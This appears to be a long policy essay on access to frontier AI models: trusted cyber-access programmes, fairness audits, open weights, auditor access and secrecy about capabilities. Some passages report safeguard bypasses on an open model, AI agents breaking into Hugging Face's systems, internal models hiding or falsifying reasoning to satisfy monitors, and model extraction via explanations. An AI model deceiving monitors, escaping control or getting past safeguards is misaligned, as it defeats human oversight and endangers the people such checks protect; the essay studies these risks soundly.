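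In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher reported that OpenAI had turned them down even though they had passed the ID check and already belonged to Anthropic's programme, which had verified them instantly. OpenAI's support team had no way to escalate the case. One post can't show how common this is, but it does show that two companies can reach opposite decisions about the same person, who may never learn why.

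An applicant's country is the hardest barrier to overcome. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI cannot approve anyone there. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed the legal environment among the reasons for refusing an applicant, along with the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to share its access. Anthropic also promised there to be more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

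The worry about compulsion is serious, because even an honest security firm can't promise to keep a tool from its government if the law lets the government demand it. But the rule makes access for every applicant in the country depend on what that government might do. A hospital there still has to defend itself against criminals, who can operate from anywhere.

Exceptions tend to go to governments, which can negotiate for access in a way that freelance researchers cannot. OpenAI's September announcement, *OpenAI extends cyber access to Ukraine for civilian defense*, offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* described similar work with NATO and allied agencies.

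### Does narrow access make anyone safer?

The case for narrow access is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Glasswing as a chance to fix flaws before similar models become generally available or reach criminals. Between April and July, Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to Claims Journal, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the total have been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of only some partners.

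But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The figures also can't show what a larger group would have found in the same months.

People outside the programme benefit when a partner repairs software they also use. A hospital that was never admitted still gets a repair to its operating system, but not to a booking system that a local contractor wrote, because no partner has a reason to look at it. Repairs can also add to the danger for a while, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack whoever has not installed the update. Small organisations with few technical staff are often the slowest to install updates. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says more generally that too many defenders still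 lack access to these models.

Whether to widen access depends largely on what an attacker could do with it. Suppose a developer could admit 9,000 more defenders, each of whom would prevent $20,000 of damage on average, or $180 million in total. Three attackers would slip in with them. If each attacker caused $10 million of damage, the cost would be $30 million and the developer should open the door. If each instead had a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion attack on a power grid, the expected cost would be $300 million and the developer should keep it shut. (The figures are invented.)

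This is a good argument for tiered access, with light requirements for malware analysis and strict ones for attacks on critical systems. Once the three attackers can get equally good help from another model, excluding them prevents little damage, while excluding the 9,000 defenders does as much harm as before. A developer should therefore review its restrictions whenever a comparable model becomes available elsewhere.

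Developers can also help defenders without giving them direct access to a model. Claude Security lets a company scan its own code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The user can't tell the model to write an attack. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, which seems right, although a list of unrepaired flaws is still worth stealing. OpenAI's partners do something similar when they use its models on a client's behalf.

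OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. These subsidies help organisations that can't afford access, but not researchers who are excluded because of their nationality or location.

### Auditing the gatekeeper

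Fairness auditors already know how to examine decisions like these, because an application for trusted access resembles a job application. An auditor would start by comparing approval rates. Suppose 400 large firms and 400 small ones apply for a tier, and reviewers reject every applicant who lacks the required evidence.

| | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 400 | 400 |
| Had the required evidence | 320 | 160 |
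| Approved | 288 | 120 |
| Approval rate among all applicants | 72% | 30% |
| Approval rate among those with the evidence | 90% | 75% |

American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate calls for an explanation if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the small firms' rate is 42 per cent of the large firms' rate, so by that standard the developer would need to explain the gap.

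The last row helps to explain the gap. If reviewers had approved 90 per cent of the small firms that had the evidence, 144 would have gained access, or 36 per cent of the small firms that applied. So 6 points of the 42-point gap come from the reviewers' decisions and the other 36 from the evidence requirement. Retraining reviewers would leave most of the gap. Accepting another kind of proof, such as a client the developer can phone, might narrow it much more.

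The reviewers' decisions still deserve attention. Among firms with the evidence, the small firms' approval rate is 83 per cent of the large firms'. That passes the four-fifths rule, but with this many applicants a 15-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The small firms may have submitted weaker files. To find out, the auditor could remove names, sizes and countries from a random sample of files and have new reviewers decide them.

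This audit needs little extra personal data, because the application already shows the applicant's type and country and, usually, something about its size. The audit can't determine whether the evidence requirement keeps attackers out. If one approved firm in 1,000 is malicious, the auditor should expect fewer than one malicious firm among the 408 approved here, too few to compare groups. The developer would have to explain why the evidence is hard for an attacker to fake, and the auditor could judge whether evidence that is easier for legitimate applicants to provide would be equally hard to fake.

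Published criteria let honest applicants prepare and let outsiders object to a bad rule. Attackers can also learn from them what to forge, but this matters less for trusted access than for a safety classifier. An attacker who reads that a firm must be a year old still has to wait a year, and Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in an independent registry. But a developer has good reason to keep secret the signs of misuse that lead it to withdraw access.

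The two schemes most clearly lack a right of appeal. Reapplying after seven days helps an applicant who has something new to submit, but not one who was refused by mistake and doesn't know what the mistake was. In a workable appeal, the developer would give the applicant a broad reason, such as "identity", "type of work" or "country", and send the file to a reviewer who had no part in the first decision. That reviewer could see the confidential evidence without disclosing it. A developer that removes access because of its own error, as OpenAI did, should have to restore it or give a new reason for refusing, without making the user start again.

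## Open weights and access for outside auditors

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls who can use the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. That includes testers without accreditation and researchers in countries where trusted access is unavailable, but also the attackers that accreditation and trusted-access schemes try to exclude.

Publishing the weights doesn't make everything about a model public. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the recipe for its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI asks for. (Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software.)

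### Why fairness advocates value openness

An outsider can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission and keep the exact version they tested. If a company updates a hosted model after a critical audit, nobody can repeat the audit. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists this stability among the benefits of open models, along with private hosting. With private hosting, a hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone else.

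Communities can also adapt an open model to needs that large companies neglect because there is little money in them. Mozilla describes a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves for East African farmers who have no signal, and a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Those communities value control over their own data, which unrestricted publication would take away.

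The third reason for open weights is to limit the concentration of power. If a few companies own all the capable models, they set the prices, choose which countries get access and decide which topics to block. Open weights give universities, small firms and governments an alternative, but the largest models need expensive servers, so organisations that can afford those servers benefit first.

Open weights can also reduce catastrophic risk. Some misalignment research requires examining a model's internal workings, which ordinary customer access doesn't allow. Defenders can also run an open model during an emergency without anyone's approval. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

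### An audit that needed no weights

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the best-known bias audits of commercial AI, used only the access that any customer could buy. It tested three programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In two standard collections of test photographs, 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the faces were lighter-skinned, so a program could score well on them while failing often on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced collection from photographs of members of parliament, ran each program on it and compared the errors. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

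The researchers sent the findings to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++, in December 2017 and named the companies publicly two months later. All three released new versions within seven months. A second audit in August 2018 measured the gap between each program's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Program | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
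|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |

The second audit added Amazon, whose program misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos, whose program misclassified 22.5 per cent. These error rates suggest that naming the first three companies made a difference, though a comparison with two others can't prove it.

Queries were enough here because the errors were frequent and the auditors already knew the right answers. The companies also hosted their programs, which helped because each could repair its own copy without customers having to install anything.

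### What publication gives up

Publishing a model's weights can make a bias easier to find but harder to remove. If the three companies had published their weights instead, customers with old copies would have kept the old errors until they chose to update. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make the general point that products sharing one open model also share its biases, and that a correction works only where somebody installs it.

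The developer's loss of control over a model is more serious with misuse. Suppose a developer learns that someone is using its hosted model to plan an attack on a water company. The developer can search its records for related requests, close the account, fix the weakness that let the requests through and, if that fails, withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, it can't do any of this for the copies. The released weights include the effects of refusal training, but users can remove them, and a skilled group can pass the altered model to people who couldn't have altered it themselves.

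Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps them closed can still release them later. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) stressed this point in arguing for other ways to get the benefits of openness.

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is a safeguard that partly survives the release of a model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed hacking data before it released the model's weights. But experiments in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) showed that such filtering can fall short in an open biology model.

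Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse. They may be right, but the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because if a private copy misbehaved, the developer would have no log of it and might never hear about it.

### How far behind the open models are

A short lag between closed and open models gives defenders little time to prepare. The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the current best open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures count from public releases, so the gap to the models that laboratories keep to themselves is probably longer.

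The gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models about 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to questions they can see.

The gap between open and closed models is larger in hacking than Raschka's overall figure. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. In July AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for two earlier open models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened again since July.

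### What they add to cyber and biological risk

The strongest recent evidence on cyber risk concerns GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before it ships them to users, so anyone can study a flaw while most people's browsers still have it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A victim who loaded a web page containing the attack could have lost files and saved passwords.

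Developers of closed models with comparable capabilities restrict and monitor their use, but nobody vets the people who download GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same attempts never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but AISI also found that the safeguards on earlier open models barely impeded its tests.

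Z.ai's account of the release sounds more careful. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, broader access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The two accounts can both be true, because a staged release gives defenders time and testers a chance to object but adds no protection to the copies people later download.

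Some open models are less capable. In July, American and British government testers scored Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, at 32 per cent on a test of building complete attacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

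The people quoted by The Next Web disagree on whether defenders gain as much as attackers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox result supports Papadatos for now, because the attacks worked before users could install the fix.

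The evidence on biology is thinner and older. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biological-threat tasks and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The copy did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models.

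This test is worth running before publishing weights because it measures what an attacker could get the model to do, including things its safeguards would normally block. But the result is 16 months old, and newer open models have long since overtaken the one tested. It is weak evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, and AISI warns against using its cyber results to infer other dangerous abilities.

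### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss relied partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives the standard version of the argument for open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

1. Specify who would do what harm, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
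3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much an open model would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The argument is appealing because a model that only repeats what is in every library adds almost no danger, and a rule that ignored what information is already available would ban harmless releases. As with trusted access, withholding a model protects few people once an equally capable one is public.

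When researchers applied the steps in 2024, they found little marginal risk in cybersecurity but considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. The largest proven increase in risk was therefore a harm to individuals, mostly women, of the kind fairness advocates campaign against. The cybersecurity finding was reasonable for the models of the time, but the Firefox attacks show why that assessment needs to be redone.

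The main objection, raised by Ziosi and colleagues, is that small additions to risk accumulate as the baseline rises. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 1 per cent a year, and each new open model raises it by a fifth above the level its predecessors set. The first developer adds only 0.2 of a percentage point and can fairly call this small. After ten releases the chance is 1 × 1.2^10, or about 6.2 per cent a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends fixing a tolerable level of total risk first. In this example, a ceiling of 3 per cent would have ruled out the seventh release.

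Using a closed model such as o3 as the baseline for an open one can also mislead a developer that compares only test scores. Someone who used o3 to plan an attack risked detection and a ban, so an open model with the same abilities would have been more useful to them. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that an open model count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

Marginal risk is still worth estimating if a fixed limit also applies. OpenAI took a step toward such a limit in 2025, when it compared gpt-oss with a danger threshold as well as with rival models. A limit on total risk is harder to enforce, because a developer whose model would exceed it can object that its competitors' models had already brought the total close to the limit.

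### What each level of access reveals

Developers can let outsiders examine a model without publishing its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access, and the table applies them to both kinds of harm.

| Auditor's access | What it can reveal about bias | What it can reveal about dangerous capabilities |
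|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Unequal errors or treatment, as in Gender Shades | What the whole system does with the requests the auditor thinks of trying |
| Partial internal access, such as the probabilities behind each word or some internal signals | Signs that the model registers a trait even when its answers look equal | Weaknesses that would take far longer to find from answers alone |
| Full weights, with the ability to inspect and retrain the model | Which internal features lead to unequal treatment | Abilities that safety training has hidden without removing them |
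| Documents: training data, methods, internal test results | Unrepresentative data, or a narrow group of people rating the model's answers | What the developer tested, what it found and what it decided to do |

Casper and his co-authors argue that an auditor who can only query a model can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent. If an auditor sends 10,000 varied requests and sees no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Over a billion similar conversations, that would allow about 300,000 failures. The rate could be higher for an attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random.

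Queries can also mislead auditors about bias. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, particularly if the developer knows the test and adjusts the system's answers to pass it. The paper's example is a chatbot that might tell users what suits their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but one with internal access can check whether the model's internal signals distinguish users who called themselves conservative from those who called themselves liberal. If they don't, the model has no basis for treating the two groups differently. The techniques for examining these signals are still imperfect, so even full access doesn't guarantee an answer.

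Another weakness of using queries to audit for dangerous capabilities is that the auditor tests the model and its filters together. A refusal might come from a model that doesn't know the answer or from a filter that an attacker will eventually get past, and the auditor needs deeper access to find out which.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the simpler method, query access, as the minimum for any audit. It points out that query results show how the system behaves in practice, regardless of its internals. Queries also carry less risk of leaking the model. The two papers are compatible because different audits need different levels of access. A journalist checking whether a tool treats women worse can start with queries, while someone certifying that a model can't help make a pathogen needs more access.

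An auditor who downloads a model's weights still lacks its documentation. With the sixteen open releases that Mozilla checked, an auditor could retrain the model and search its internal signals, but could not trace a bias to the data that caused it.

### Permission to test, and tests in 2025 and 2026

Terms of service for hosted models commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a company may ban an outside tester whose requests look like an attacker's. The threat of prosecution under American computer crime law has receded. In 2020 a federal court held that researchers who wanted to test job websites for discrimination would not commit a crime merely by breaking the sites' terms, and since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. It is less clear whether a bias audit counts as security research, and neither the ruling nor the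 policy stops a company from closing an account or bringing a civil claim.

In 2024 hundreds of researchers and campaigners signed an open letter that asked AI companies for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice now make a similar promise for models with systemic risk. They agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet conditions such as leaving users' private data alone and not endangering the public. But the Code is voluntary, and SB 53 has no equivalent. People who download an open model face less risk because they don't need an account that the company could ban.

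Invited testers have had much deeper access. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given AISI versions of its models with some safeguards removed, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its automated monitors. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI could fix these because it still controlled the system, and AISI never needed its own copy of the weights.

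Governments have also tested open models, usually with less advance notice. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Twenty-two days later, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. The findings were useful to defenders but came too late to affect the release. The preliminary test of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, before Moonshot's promised release of the weights at the end of the month. If it had revealed a grave danger, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, though the test gave neither government the power to require this.

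### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

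The waiver does not apply to models with systemic risk. The developer of such a model must provide the documentation, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against attackers and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. This limit is sensible because it spares a university that publishes a small translation model while covering the releases that could do the most damage. It also prevents developers from avoiding their safety duties by giving a model away.

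Several of these duties are hard to carry out after a model's weights are published. A developer can't report incidents that happen on machines it has no access to. The Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a model, which would close the official download page, but existing copies would keep working. For an open model, the duties therefore have to take effect mostly before release. The United States has no equivalent. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly did not cover open models, at least as of August.

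### Whether structured access can replace publication

*Structured access* lets chosen outsiders study a model closely but not copy it. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their own methods remotely on the developer's servers, work in a secure room at its offices, or accept legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. They compare the secure room with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Remote access needs care because some combinations of internal signals would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights.

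When auditors test for dangerous capabilities, structured access can replace most of what published weights would give them, and in some ways it is better. Auditors can see training data and internal test results that open releases leave out, and they can finish before the public gets the model. If they find a problem, the developer can fix it everywhere the model is used.

Giving auditors access is a weaker substitute for open weights in fairness work, because the developer usually decides who gets in. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial gender classifiers for Gender Shades without being invited, and a company that chooses its auditors can avoid the ones likely to embarrass it. A regulator could choose the auditors instead. Developers could also offer query access to everybody, with a legal safe harbour, and keep old versions available so that others can repeat a test. Together, these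 measures would allow another audit like Gender Shades without published weights.

Access for auditors doesn't give a hospital a private model or a community a model of its own, as open weights can. But much of what fairness advocates want from openness is possible with models that are of little use to an attacker. A cassava app small enough for a phone, for example, doesn't need GLM-5.3's abilities. The conflict is therefore mainly about the most capable releases. Developers should decide whether to release weights based on what a model can do, rather than on whether it is behind the frontier. The frontier keeps moving, and GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox while trailing the best closed models by half a year.

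For models above that line, Tse and colleagues suggest intermediate options, including downloads for approved users only. A university could then adapt a powerful model to a neglected language on its own servers. But every approved copy must be guarded, and a single leak would make the model public permanently.

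## Explanations, public disclosure and secrecy about capabilities

Outsiders who can't examine a model depend on what its developer, or an organisation that uses it, tells them. Responsible AI frameworks encourage companies to disclose more, while frontier safety frameworks add reasons to disclose less, because a detail that helps a regulator may also help an attacker. The two conflict over a fairly small set of facts, since most of what people need to challenge a decision is useless to someone planning an attack.

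### Explaining one decision

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. She asked how the assessment worked, and the credit agency argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR entitles people in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data. The court said a complicated formula would not be enough, because few people could follow it, and suggested telling her how different data about her would have changed the result.

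For an applicant rejected by the warehouse CV-sorter, such an explanation might be one sentence: "Your application would have reached a recruiter if it had shown 12 months of experience instead of seven."

The GDPR's right to explanation mainly covers decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act adds a right to explanation when a person bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, such as when a recruiter reads an applicant's score and then rejects them. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides it. Before the 2025 ruling, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation, and a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, found the AI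 Act's wording much clearer. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, supports both rights on practical grounds, because people who don't know why a lender or an employer refused them can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision.

These explanations do little to help or hinder the prevention of catastrophes. The sentence about 12 months' experience doesn't help anyone build a weapon, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether the model behind the CV-sorter would help someone attack a power grid.

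### Describing the whole model

A system card is more useful for that, because it describes the model across all its uses. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets minimum contents for the report that a developer publishes with each new frontier model. Every developer must give the release date, languages, output formats, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law.

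In Europe, the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on a model, such as the CV-sorter's vendor. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer has 14 days to give such a company the documents and must keep them for 10 years. The Code recommends publishing the documents but does not require it.

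System cards don't show how a model arrives at its answers. To learn that, researchers have to study the model's internal signals, which they have done both to reduce hiring bias and to look for deception. The results are too technical to be useful to a rejected applicant, but they could be valuable evidence about misalignment because they don't depend on what the model writes about itself.

### How an explanation can give a model away

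Companies have a reasonable worry about explanations, which is that enough of them can reveal the model. Suppose a CV-sorter multiplies each of 100 inputs by a fixed weight and adds a constant:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

To copy the tool, a competitor must find 101 numbers: b and the 100 weights. If the tool returns exact scores for invented applications, 101 well-chosen queries are enough. With every input at zero, the score is b. With the first input at one and the rest at zero, the score is b + w₁, so subtracting b gives the first weight. The same method gives the other 99 weights.

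Now suppose the vendor also explains each score by giving its *gradient*, a list of how much the score would rise for a one-unit increase in each input. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query reveals the whole formula. For example, with two inputs, an applicant with four years' experience and two gaps in employment scores 22, and the gradient is 3 for experience and −5 for gaps. The constant must then be 22 − (3 × 4) + (5 × 2), or 20.

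Researchers have known since at least 2018 that explanations can make a model easier to copy. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that one gradient is enough to recover a linear model that has no constant term. It also proved that, for a small two-layer neural network, gradients cut the number of queries needed by a factor roughly equal to the network's number of inputs. The paper included tests on image models. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, a copy of a network that reads handwritten digits reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones.

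The result doesn't carry over directly to large language models. The proof covers two-layer networks under particular mathematical conditions, and Milli and colleagues left open whether it extends to three layers. A large language model has far more layers and many billions of weights, and a gradient describes its behaviour only close to one input. Companies that sell access to these models normally return text, not gradients. A chatbot's written explanation of an answer is also an output, and it may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

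The one-sentence explanation an applicant receives is also much less informative than a gradient. It gives one point on the boundary between acceptance and rejection, and a competitor would typically need about 100 such points, all exact, to work out a linear rule with 100 inputs. A vendor can therefore protect the tool by explaining decisions only for real applicants, not made-up ones.

An explanation is more dangerous when it concerns a safety classifier. The attacker in the earlier example needed 69 attempts for an even chance of getting a dangerous request past a filter. If each refusal listed the words that had triggered the filter, and this raised the chance of success per attempt from 1 to 5 per cent, the attacker would need only 14 attempts for the same even chance. These figures are invented. An innocent biologist deserves a reason when the filter blocks a question, but giving only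 the broad category of the reason and a way to reach a human reviewer would provide most of the benefit at much less risk.

### Test questions and safeguards

Frontier developers keep secrets about four main things: hazardous test content, the design of safeguards, reasoning traces and the abilities of unreleased models.

The case for secrecy is strongest for test content. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen may include expert-written questions about the hardest steps, and their answers. Publishing it would help an attacker learn those steps. It would also spoil the test, because the questions would soon end up in training data.

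But a developer can withhold the questions and still publish who wrote them, how graders marked the answers and how well human experts scored. Companies often omit these details too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers publish many test results but often disclose too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Knowing the overlap would help readers judge whether a reassuring score was real, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use that information.

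Secrecy about safeguards is more debatable. Cryptographers assume that an enemy knows the design of a system and keep only the key secret, because designs leak and a key is easy to change. A safety classifier has no key. Its weak points are part of how it works, and an attacker who has the design can search for them in private. A developer therefore has good reason to hide the classifier's training examples and the score at which it blocks a request, though a critic could argue that a safeguard which fails once people understand it is a poor one. The developer can still publish how long expert testers took to get past the classifier, so the public can judge how much protection it gives without learning how to bypass it.

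### Hidden reasoning traces

Many developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, or none of it. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full trace. A competitor can send a model thousands of problems and train its own model on the replies, a technique called *distillation*. A model learns more from the full trace for a maths problem than from the answer alone, because the trace shows every step, including mistakes and how they were corrected.

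This commercial reason overlaps with a safety reason, because a competitor's copy would gain some of the original's abilities without its monitoring. A trace may also contain hazardous details that the model left out of its answer.

In 2024, OpenAI gave another argument for hiding traces. If customers read the full trace, the developer will want it to be polite and free of embarrassing remarks. Training a model to write such a trace could teach it to keep bad reasoning out of the text while still reasoning that way. A trace that only monitors read can stay rough, so it may show the model's reasoning more accurately. However, users have sometimes obtained reasoning that developers meant to hide.

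Users lose a way to find mistakes when they see only a summary of a model's reasoning. Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose model to rank applicants, and the full reasoning trace includes a remark that one of them will probably take maternity leave. That remark would be important evidence of discrimination, but a three-line summary could easily omit it, and the employer would see only a ranking and a plausible reason.

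Auditors lose more, because traces are one of the few ways to distinguish an agent's accident from a deliberate act. Traces are still imperfect evidence, as Anthropic found when it had to correct its first account of its models' break-ins. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from unnamed sources that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false version to satisfy human monitors. If so, an auditor who saw only a summary would be relying on a condensed account of a trace that might itself be false or omit the model's reasoning.

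The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice offers a sensible compromise. Developers give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the traces, and also provide traces from the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no riskier than ones already judged safe are exempt. If traces become harder for people to read, the developer may need to report the change to the AI Office. Auditors can work under a duty of confidentiality, so developers can comply without giving competitors training data. The compromise doesn't help the employer, who still gets only the summary.

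### Models that nobody outside has seen

The November report by Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

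OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

Outsiders can't check most of these claims because the sources are anonymous and the models are private, but some of the models' effects are public. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. Companies have a reason to announce a proof but very little reason to announce a breach, so the public learns more about what these models can do in mathematics than about what they can do to a computer network.

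Companies have good reasons for some secrecy about capabilities. Rivals could learn from a detailed account of a new ability what is achievable, which may speed up a race, and foreign intelligence services could learn what is worth stealing. But a company can disclose that an internal model has passed the company's own danger threshold for hacking without giving any instructions. This disclosure would give hospitals and software companies a reason to repair their systems sooner, and legislators a chance to act before the model's release.

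Current rules require very little public disclosure about models that stay inside a company. The public report required by California's SB 53 is due when a developer makes a model available to a third party, so a model used only internally never triggers one. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

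The EU Code has a similar gap. Its main document on each model, the Model Report, is due when the developer puts the model on the European market. The AI Office gets some earlier warning, because developers must describe in each report, in general terms, how they expect their models to change, including the techniques they plan to use over the next six months. They must also estimate in their safety frameworks when their models will reach the next level of risk. These are only forecasts, though, and a model already running inside the company may exceed them.

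### How much companies publish

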